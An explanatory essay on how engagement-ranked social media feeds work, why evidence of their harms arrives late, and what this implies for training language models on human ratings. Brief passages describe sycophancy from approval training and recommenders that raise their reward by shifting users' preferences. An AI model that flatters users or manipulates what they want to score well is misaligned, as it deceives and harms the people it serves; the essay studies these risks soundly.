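# Slow evidence of harm from recommender systems and what it means for correcting language models

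## How engagement ranking works and why its effects show late

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a service sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). Most of them show the posts with the highest expected engagement first. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

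Critics blame these feeds for shorter attention, political hostility and worse mental health among young people. The companies that run them could see within days how a change to the feed affected engagement, but evidence on the suspected harms took years to arrive, and researchers still dispute much of it. The question of timing has since come up again with chatbots built on large language models, which developers train partly on people's approval of the answers. A person can approve of an answer that turns out badly for them a year later.

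### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains how engagement ranking works. Narayanan drew on published engineering papers and on the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took from Facebook.

When a user opens the app, a fast and rough filter cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. On Facebook most of these used to come from friends and from pages the user followed, while on YouTube any video can qualify. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It works mainly from past behaviour: how did people with a similar record respond to similar posts? The system next multiplies each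 probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score(user, post) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of response, w₁ is the weight on that response, and n is the number of kinds. The software then sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen. The software estimates the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights by hand, so the weights reflect the company's view of which responses are good.

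The best-known set of weights comes from Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported the point scale from internal documents. A like counted 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text counted 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare counted 30, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. Hagey and Horwitz describe the scale as the company's measure of the change's success. Narayanan treats the same numbers as the weights in the ranking formula. He is probably right, but he reconstructed the formula from Haugen's documents and Facebook's public descriptions.

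For example, one user's feed might have two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photograph and an angry post about the town's new parking charges. The invented figures below are the responses the model predicts from 10,000 showings of each post to similar users, so 40 likes means a 0.004 probability of a like.

| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Significant comments | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with weights 1, 5 and 30 |
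|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 40 | 8 | 1 | 49 | 110 |
| Parking charges | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 160 |

With equal weights, the photograph wins easily. With the 2018 weights, it scores 40 + 40 + 30 = 110 and the parking post scores 10 + 30 + 120 = 160, so the parking post ranks first. The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both columns. If the first two weights stay at 1 and 5 and the comment weight is c, the photograph scores 80 + c and the parking post scores 40 + 4c, so the parking post ranks first when c exceeds 13⅓.

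The small probabilities in the table are roughly realistic. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends to them, and that even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. The predictions are poor for any one person on any one post but good in aggregate, which is why changing the weights can shift a great deal of attention across a platform without any single user noticing.

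The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past responses, so a comment with thirty times the weight of a like is not quite worth thirty likes. A rare response needs a large weight to move the score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about the code that X has published, uses this to rebut a popular claim that one report from a user cancels 468 likes. That figure comes from dividing one weight by another (234 by 0.5), but the formula uses the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report a particular post, not the number of reports.

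Outsiders can follow X's ranking weights better than any other platform's. When the company, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in 2023, a like carried half the weight of a retweet, a reply 27 times the weight, and a reply that the original author answered 75 times, according to an analysis cited in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the January 2026 release as having a model that predicts 15 kinds of response, with negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. That release omitted the values of the weights. JOPR, an anonymous blogger, reads the weights in a later release as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If this reading is right, a reply went from 54 times the weight of a like to 10 times, and ordinary users had no way of noticing when this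 happened.

### What the platforms optimized, and when

Amazon deployed a recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix in 2000, but social platforms made the technique central only in the 2010s. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Mosseri (2016), the executive in charge of the feed, justified ranking by saying that friends were posting far more than anyone could read. In 2010 Facebook still ranked posts with a hand-made formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item (photographs above text, for example) and the item's age. Machine learning replaced it soon after.

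YouTube made the first well-documented change of target. In early 2011 its engineers had set their machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views surged. According to Business Insider, the team then found that users were hopping from one video to the next instead of watching long ones through. Misleading thumbnails did well. In March 2012 the company re-tuned its suggested videos to favour watch time, and that October it began doing the same for search (The Next Web, 2012). In a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that total viewing time had risen "immediately" and that it took longer viewing as a signal that viewers were happier with what they found.

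Clicks and watch time are both proxies, which are measurable quantities that a system is optimized for in place of the outcome people care about, here something like an evening well spent. YouTube could discover the problem with clicks because its logs also recorded viewing times, and the two measures didn't match. If longer viewing left some people worse off, the logs contained no third measure that could have shown it.

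Facebook changed its approach after comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. It drew up the MSI plan quickly that December, according to internal documents that Metz reported on for CNN Business in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Mosseri (2018) announced the change in January in *Bringing People Closer Together*, promising a feed that would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected time on the site to fall, and it did. Hagey and Horwitz report that internal tests in August 2018 also found that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved, so the change had worked by the measures the company watched most closely.

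Facebook changed its ranking weights repeatedly. Starting in 2017, an emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) in the Washington Post. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to four times that of a like in 2018 and eventually to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second fix also failed, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says that nobody outside the company can tell without more documents.

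Short-video feeds took engagement ranking furthest. ByteDance launched TikTok in 2016, and TikTok's main feed depends very little on whom a user follows. Users swipe through videos instead of choosing them, and the system records how long they watch each one. Narayanan estimates that a person who watches for an hour a day leaves records on more than half a million videos in four years. By 2023, TikTok's success had pushed Instagram and Facebook to start shifting towards the same design, though Instagram reversed part of the change after its users protested. The main signal became how long a user pauses before the next swipe, which takes no deliberate effort, unlike a comment. Narayanan worries that such signals record impulse better than judgement.

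### A fast loop and a slow one

Platforms choose between versions of a feed by A/B test. They give the new version to a random sample of users, leave the rest on the old one and compare how often each group opens the app, how long it stays and what it clicks. Results come in within days. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company turned ranking off. The employee also thought that ranking had made friendship on the site less meaningful, since people could now add acquaintances and never see their posts. The presentation supported this second claim with an argument, whereas the employee called the evidence for the drop in engagement "extensive, and nearly universal".

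Narayanan illustrates the limits of A/B tests with four reasons a person might quit an app. If the recommendations are dull, or gripping but leave people feeling bad an hour later, a test detects the problem because people in the group shown the new recommendations stop coming back. Another person might enjoy the app for six months and then conclude that it has done them no lasting good. Companies make many changes in six months and seldom run a test that long, so they can't tell which change drove that person away. Someone else might quit because of what the app is doing to the country. No A/B test of any length can detect this, because people in the comparison group live in the same country and suffer the same damage.

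A toy model in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes the third case more exact. The paper treats the user and the recommender as two linked systems, each with an internal state that changes in response to the other's output. In the toy model, the user's state is an attention span. At each step, the new attention span is half the old one plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. The platform records watch time but not attention span.

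If quality holds steady at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then falls to 0.5 and stays there, watch time drops at once to 1, then to 0.75, then to 0.625, and gradually approaches 0.5. The first reading shows two thirds of the eventual loss, and the rest arrives later, when the engineers may already have changed several other things. The early reading in this example at least has the right sign, but early readings can also have the wrong one. In a Facebook test, sending more notifications raised engagement in the short run and lowered it over a year. The company found out only because it had kept that particular test running.

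Even there the outcome was engagement, which the company could measure. Logs don't directly record mood, habits or political feeling, so researchers have to ask people about them, usually more than once, and then work out what caused any change. Four terms from that work come up often.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60. The standard deviation (SD) describes how much a measure varies across people, and researchers use it as a common unit for effect sizes. Adult men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.03 SD on height would be about 2 millimetres.

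A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the condition. A/B tests are randomized experiments, and academics can run them too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that either left their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds unchanged or re-ordered them in one of five ways, for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

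In a natural experiment, researchers use variation that they did not create. For example, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news outlets' posts with reactions to posts from shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which Facebook's measures against news should not have affected. Suppose reactions to news fell by 40% and reactions to the other pages fell by 10%. Under this method, called difference-in-differences, researchers would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to the change in the feed. This is valid only if reactions to both kinds of page would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers have to assume because the pages were not randomly assigned.

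### Five stages of delay

Feedback latency is the time between a change to a system and usable evidence of what the change did. For a harm, it helps to split the full delay into five stages: the harm begins, someone notices it, someone identifies its cause, someone corrects the cause, and the people affected recover.

The 2018 Facebook change gives rough dates for most of these. If it did harm, the harm began in the first months of 2018. Facebook's own researchers noticed and warned internally, starting with user surveys that summer. Outsiders had to wait until March 2019, when Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported figures from NewsWhip, a firm that tracks social media, on the rise in articles about divisive topics. Those figures fell well short of showing that the new ranking caused the rise, because the news itself had also changed and NewsWhip had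 no version of Facebook without the new ranking to compare with. Facebook seems to have had something close to that. Cameron and colleagues list an internal document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", and a holdout is a group of users whom a company leaves on the old version.

Facebook made a first partial correction in spring 2020, when it stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In August 2021 it said it was widening tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The company had taken about a month to go from plan to launch, but it took more than two years to make the first correction and three and a half to make a broader one. Hagey and Horwitz give no date for recovery. Publishers and parties had spent those years adapting to the 2018 weights, and changing the weights again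 does not by itself undo that.

Two kinds of harm lengthen these stages most. The first is delayed harm, which appears, or can be measured, only long after the exposure that caused it. The extra notifications at Facebook are a mild example, since every measurement was misleading for months. Such a delay mostly makes the harm slower to notice.

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so few single cases can be traced to the cause. Stray and colleagues found that their re-ordered feeds lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 SD on average, including a narrowing of about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer gap. The platforms' ordinary ranking was therefore leaving people that much further apart than they might have been. Nobody can feel a difference that small in themselves, and no doctor or journalist could find it by talking to users one at a time, but it might matter across a whole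 electorate. By the usual formula, a plain comparison of two groups needs roughly 17,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. Stray and colleagues managed with fewer, partly because they surveyed people both before and after the treatment and could look at changes within each person. Attribution is therefore the slow stage for diffuse harms, even when the harm begins promptly.

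### How language models learn from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent but not helpful, so developers train it further. In the classic version, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers usually assume that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, the rater chooses A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the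 pairs directly. Others have a second AI system do part of the rating, following written principles.

Ordinary users can also supply the signal. Chatbot services offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and companies A/B test versions of a model much as Facebook tests versions of its feed. A known risk of training on approval is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the update had made it sycophantic.

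The reward number r has the same role as the weighted sum in a feed. Both are predictions of how a person will respond, each is used as a proxy for whether the person is well served, and in both cases the software changes to raise the prediction. The timing is also similar, because a rater usually judges an answer within minutes of reading it. A rating of advice about a marriage, a loan or a medicine therefore goes into the training data before anyone has acted on the advice.

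## Why trial and error works badly when feedback is late

Engineers improve most products by trial and error. They release a version, see what goes wrong, fix it and release another. Releasing and fixing a feed or a chatbot takes days or weeks, so the pace of improvement depends mostly on how soon someone can see what went wrong. A few simple calculations show what changes when noticing a problem takes years. Their figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real platform.

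### More users and newer versions

If a product's user base doubles every year and researchers need five years to establish whether the product harms people, one million users at the start become 32 million by the time the evidence arrives. If nobody leaves, 31 of every 32 current users joined after the study began. In general, the user base grows by a factor of 2^(T/D), where T is the feedback latency and D is the doubling time. Cutting the latency from five years to two would cut the factor from 32 to 4. This mostly concerns young services, because mature ones can't keep doubling.

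The product also changes while the study runs. If a company releases a new version every six months, ten newer versions will have come out by the end of a five-year study. A study of the old version can't show whether the harm comes from something all the versions share or from something an engineer removed years ago. For example, a five-year study of Facebook's 2018 weights would have reported on a formula that the company had already changed.

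### Corrections that overshoot

Late evidence can also make corrections harmful. Let x(t) be the product's error at step t, where zero is ideal, a positive number means too much of something (angry posts, say) and a negative number means too little. At every step the engineers correct by a fraction k of the error they have measured, but the measurement is L steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−L)

Suppose the error has been 8 for some time when the corrections begin. With no delay and k = 1, it disappears in one step. With a delay of one step and the same k, it runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0, repeating forever, because the engineers keep correcting an error they have already removed. With a delay of five steps, the error swings further and further from zero even when k = 0.5, reaching −18 after seven steps and 37 after seventeen.

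The error shrinks to zero only if k is positive and below 2cos(πL/(2L+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits this result to two earlier works. *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), one of the two, appeared in a journal of population biology, a field where delays of this kind are common.

| Delay in steps (L) | Upper limit on k |
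|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

When evidence arrives late, engineers can make only small corrections. If they revise a product every six months using evidence that is five years old, the delay is ten steps, and each revision has to remove less than 15% of the measured error for the error to die out. Close to that limit, the error still swings back and forth for a long time. Even with a delay of five steps, each revision has to remove less than about 7% of the measured error to avoid any overshoot.

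The equation assumes that engineers ignore earlier corrections that have not yet taken full effect. Real engineers could keep a record of those corrections and hold back until they took effect. But to do this well, they would need to know how much each change will eventually achieve, and they are still waiting for that evidence. They could also make one full correction and then wait for the result. This approach is stable but allows only two corrections in a decade.

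### Small average effects and many affected people

A diffuse harm can be too small for most studies to find and still affect many people. Suppose a feed raises everyone's score on a depression questionnaire by 0.05 SD. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the effect in SDs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.05 this gives about 6,300 people per group. A study with 1,000 per group would detect the effect about one time in five, and most such studies would report that they had found nothing.

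If the scores follow a bell curve and doctors classify anyone more than 2 SD above the original mean as ill, about 22,750 people in every million are past that threshold before the change and about 25,590 are afterwards. That is roughly 2,800 more per million, or a rise of an eighth. A doctor with 1,000 patients would see 26 cases instead of 23 and would not find that unusual. Researchers who counted cases and ignored exact scores would need about 46,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

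The figure of 2,800 depends on everyone's score moving equally. If a tenth of users shifted by 0.5 SD and the rest didn't change, the average would be the same, but about 4,400 extra people per million would cross the threshold instead of 2,800. If the users who changed had all started far below the threshold, the number could be close to zero. An average effect alone can't distinguish these cases.

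Comparing individuals can also miss effects that pass from one person to another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationwide US Facebook experiment that let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

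### Effects that outlast their cause

Hysteresis means that an effect persists after its cause has gone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate it with Duolingo, a language-learning app. If randomly chosen long-standing users stopped using the app for a week as part of a trial, they would remain about as fluent as before, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the app had taught them little.

Suppose a language app's users gain 1 point of fluency a week for 150 weeks, and lose half a point in a week without practice. After a one-week trial, the users who stopped have 149.5 points and those who carried on have 151. The measured effect is 1.5 points, which is 1% of the 150 points the app had taught them before the trial.

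In many social media trials, researchers ask users to stop, because people who have never used social media are hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no reason to expect attitudes or mental health that took years to change to revert within weeks. An experiment on X's feed later found this kind of asymmetry between exposure and withdrawal in political opinions. Short trials can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them.

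However, anyone who already believes in a harm can use hysteresis to explain away every trial in which stopping made no difference. Anyone who makes this argument needs separate evidence that the harm built up in the first place, for instance from comparing places that got a service early with places that got it late.

Hysteresis affects correction as well as measurement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a platform's effect on society to a match on dry tinder, where taking the match away doesn't put out a fire that has already started. If polarization works like this, a company could identify the right cause, remove it completely and see no improvement.

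### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car (Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In 1908 people could easily change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

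Feeds fit the first half of this dilemma better than the second, because the main obstacle to correcting them is finding out what a change has done. Facebook could have undone its 2018 change as quickly as it made it, even if publishers and political parties had adapted by then.

Collingridge thought that trying to predict a technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant in practice keeping alternatives available, preferring many small units to a few large ones and avoiding high fixed costs. Software seems to meet these standards very well, but in the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct only if people can also discover the mistake "quickly and cheaply". By that definition, a change to a feed is hard to correct if its harms take five years to appear, even if an engineer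 could undo it in an afternoon.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice is hardest to follow when it matters most. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected it to be a problem and the instruments didn't exist. A company designing a feed has similar difficulty knowing which outcomes to track, in how many users, and for how many years. Croy's own answer is that prediction comes in degrees. An electric car maker in 1990 could foresee far more than a car maker in 1908, and by the same reasoning anyone who launches a feed today knows more than Facebook did in 2006.

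History also counts against the bleakest reading of Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial countries have controlled many technological risks rather well since the 1970s, usually after a delay. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power station pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a few skilled organisations could build in layers of precaution.

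The same article finds control harder when the causal mechanism is new, when the harm depends on how people behave, or when a technology has broad and loosely defined uses. The first two conditions apply to feeds. Chemists can explain what a pollutant does after it leaves a chimney, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the weight a feed gives to comments affects a teenager or an electorate. The article counts late control as a success only where the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden or irreversible damage. With strong hysteresis, late control would leave much of the harm in place.

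### Hidden problems and slow ones

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) asks when the cycle of trying, observing and fixing fails. He writes about advanced AI, but most of his examples come from other fields. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while the customers' experience slowly gets worse. This can happen without anyone planning it, because practices that hide errors earn bonuses and so spread. Wentworth thinks training language models on human ratings hides problems in the same way.

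Wentworth's example of a slow problem is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel could not show what it would do to people. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, which is in effect what happened. He adds that harms of this sort may not show up in death counts, as when lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive.

Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. So scientists were already studying the hazard of lead while leaded petrol was in use, and part of the delay came from the dominance of one expert. This makes leaded petrol a weaker example of a harm that nobody could have seen earlier, but more relevant to social media, where companies hold much of the data.

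Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, on which goals trial and error can serve. If Christiano wants Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. If he wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, he can't do this, because he can't quickly see whether he has succeeded. He still needs data, but he also needs to understand why a method should lead to a good outcome. Christiano draws the same contrast between other pairs of goals, such as raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

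The claim that trial and error serves only quickly measurable goals is too strong if taken literally, since medical researchers improve treatments through trials that last for years. But unlike a drug, a feed changes while the trial runs. Christiano also allows that people can cope for a while by noticing where a proxy fails and choosing a better one, much as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time. He expects this to become harder as systems grow more complex.

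### Systems that gain by changing what people want

Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers studied the more troubling possibility that a recommender could do well on its measure by changing the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the general case, in which a learning system alters the inputs it will later receive. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Carroll and colleagues, applied the idea to users' tastes.

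Suppose local news gets 10 clicks per hundred showings every week. Betting tips get 8 in the first week, but people acquire a taste for them, so the figure rises by 1 with each week of exposure. If each is shown a hundred times a week for ten weeks, local news gets 100 clicks in total and betting tips get 8 + 9 + … + 17 = 125. A system that maximizes only the current week's clicks will keep showing local news. If engineers instead use reinforcement learning to maximize the ten-week total, the system will learn to show betting tips, even though no engineer chose to give people a taste for gambling.

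One proposed remedy was to keep recommenders myopic, so that they optimize only for the immediate response. Carroll and colleagues replied that myopic systems can also shift preferences. In the example, if betting tips had started at 11 clicks instead of 8, the myopic system would have shown them from the first week and the user's taste for them would still have grown, although nothing would have rewarded the system for that growth.

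"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is released. The method models these changes using past records of behaviour, then trains the recommender to stay close to behaviour that its designers consider safe. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. If the method worked on real platforms, it would considerably shorten the wait for evidence. However, someone has to decide which changes are bad, since some are harmless, such as coming to love opera through recommendations. The model can also miss harms that don't affect what people click, because it learns only from records of interactions.

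These papers show that the incentive exists, but neither shows that Facebook or YouTube changed people's tastes this way. If they did, asking users would be a poor check, because after ten weeks the new gambler may sincerely say that the feed is better than ever.

### How much users can notice and correct

Critics of Wentworth have replied that iteration can work to varying degrees, because feedback can be more or less prompt and informative, and researchers can often restate a hard problem so that they can test part of it early. The stability limits in the table above support them, since the limit falls smoothly as the delay grows. Cutting the delay from ten steps to five nearly doubles the correction that engineers can safely make, so even partial improvements in evidence are worth having. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) defends a modest version of this view for advanced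 AI. It offers a guess that careful iteration towards a fully correctable AI system has only about an 11% chance of success, but expresses doubt that anyone has shown it must fail.

The reply does not establish how much the delay can be shortened for a given harm. An early test measures a stand-in for the harm, such as a mood score after two weeks, and someone still has to check that it predicts the outcome years later. Some delays also have a minimum length. The first direct evidence of how a feed used at age ten affects people at eighteen takes eight years to collect.

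Others argue that users notice when a widely used product is slightly misaligned with what they want. They give the example of Facebook, where many users can tell from experience that the feed is optimised for clicks. This argument is plausible for annoyances such as misleading headlines. It is weaker for echo chambers, because people tend not to notice when they are in one, although they can often recognise one when somebody else is in it. It fails for diffuse harms like the 0.05 SD shift, which people would attribute to school, work or the news if they felt them at all.

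A related economic argument is that a company optimizing an unpopular metric will soon choose another, because unhappy customers are bad for business. Instagram's partial retreat from TikTok's design fits this account. According to a comment on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, such pressure works only if enough consumers can recognise the problem. Instagram's users could see the change as soon as they opened the app. But even a user who suspects that a feed is dividing the country gains little by leaving it, because the country stays just as divided.

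The argument also doesn't explain what happens to problems that users can't see. If a product has 50 problems that users notice and 50 that they don't, and the company fixes half of the remaining noticeable ones in each round, about 3 noticeable problems remain after four rounds. Complaints have then fallen by 94%, but the total number of problems has fallen by only 47%.

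## Surveys and population trends

Researchers were surveying people about their moods and political feelings long before anyone worried about recommender feeds. Monitoring the Future, a survey of US school pupils, began in 1975, and by the 1970s political scientists were asking Americans how warmly they felt towards each party. Correlations from such surveys were therefore the first evidence available, and much of the public argument is still about them.

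### The case that social media harmed teenagers

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and three colleagues used large US school surveys to argue that depressive symptoms and suicide among teenagers had risen after 2010, and that more screen time had contributed. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of New York University have since made the fullest case for this in a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (edited by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026).

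Haidt and Rausch think that social media is unsafe for the teenagers who use it today, and that its spread in the early 2010s was a substantial cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries. They concede that the second claim is harder to establish, because surveys and experiments run today can't show on their own what started a trend more than ten years ago.

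The evidence cited for the trend comes from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell by a statistically significant amount in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Both changes came before the pandemic. The start of the wider decline is less clear. A commentary in Flux by a social work researcher dates the rise in depression and suicide among young people from the mid-2000s, when few teenagers could have had a smartphone.

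Their main evidence about individuals comes from a 2019 study by Kelly and colleagues. It covered 10,904 British 14-year-olds in the Millennium Cohort Study, which has followed the same children since they were born around 2000. Depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, close to the ratio for sleeping less than seven hours a night (2.45) and well above the ratio for poverty (1.22). About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used social media for at least five hours a day.

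### A much smaller number from the same teenagers

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known reply in January 2019. They objected that a researcher using one of these surveys can choose among thousands of reasonable analyses and report only one. Monitoring the Future, for example, has 13 usable questions on mood and self-esteem and 11 on technology. A researcher must decide whether to measure well-being by averaging all 13 answers or only four of them, whether to count television as technology, and whether to adjust for family background.

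They used specification curve analysis, which means running all the defensible versions of an analysis and looking at the full range of results. Orben's *Improving Transparency*, the thesis version of the work, reports 372 defensible analyses for one US survey, 40,966 for another and about 604 million for the British cohort, of which she ran 20,004. The table gives the median result for each survey. A figure of −0.05 means that a teenager whose use is one SD above average tends to score 0.05 SD lower on well-being.

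| Survey | Adolescents | All technology | Social media alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 74,814 | −0.035 | no separate question |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | −0.032 | −0.056 |

Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and Orben and Przybylski concluded that this was too little to justify a policy change.

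The British teenagers in the last row belong to the cohort that Kelly and colleagues studied, at about the same age. One team found that heavy users had twice the risk of depression, and the other found almost no association. Both results can be right, because "variation explained" is small even for large differences in risk when few people are affected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and that 20 of them are depressed, compared with 90 of the other 900. Heavy users then have twice the rate of depression, but heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed.

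So a low percentage doesn't show that an effect is unimportant. Suppose Kelly's ratio for girls were entirely causal, and all the other girls had the same risk as the lightest users. Heavy use by a quarter of girls would then raise the number with depression by about 41%. The assumption that the ratio is causal is the weak point of this calculation.

Across all technologies in the British cohort, Orben's median correlation was −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. Differences in family income, the mother's distress and similar background factors might therefore account for nearly all of the average link. But the controls also included how close teenagers were to their parents and whether they disliked school. If heavy use weakens that closeness or makes teenagers dislike school, adjusting for these factors removes part of the harm being measured. Researchers can't tell from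 a survey taken at one moment whether such factors influence technology use or result from it.

### Which teenagers and which feelings

Haidt and Rausch argue that many null results come from "blending" different outcomes or technologies. A review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall well-being, 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. The overall measure also included social well-being, so a teenager who felt more anxious but better connected could have the same overall score. The US survey with no separate social media question blended technologies by asking pupils for their total hours across games consoles, texting, YouTube and Instagram.

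Looking only at depression in girls who use social media heavily is reasonable if that was the claim from the start, but it is also the kind of choice Orben and Przybylski were worried about. New data offer a fairer test. In 2022 PISA asked more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries how long they spent on social media and how satisfied they were with their lives. In Western Europe, girls who used it for over seven hours a day rated their satisfaction almost a point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than an hour. Elsewhere the gap for girls was about half as large. For boys it was almost half a point in Western Europe and close to zero in the other countries. The pattern for girls has therefore held up better than one produced by a lucky choice of subgroup would, at least as a correlation.

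The average also hides how widely scores vary. In a chapter of the same volume, Twenge and two co-authors report that the heaviest users were more likely than light users to give either the lowest scores or a perfect ten, most clearly among boys. Scores were similarly spread out among teenagers who used no social media. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that those who used it for less than an hour a day did better than those who didn't use it at all. It is therefore risky to extrapolate in a straight line from little use to heavy use. Haidt and Rausch do something like this when they infer, from a finding that the odds of depression rise by 13% with each daily hour, that average use goes with over 50% more risk than little or none.

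Hours of use are also a poor measure because people estimate them badly. The researcher writing in Flux found a weaker link with mental health when phones recorded the hours than when people estimated them. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, part of the correlation comes from misreporting. Random errors would instead make a real link look weaker.

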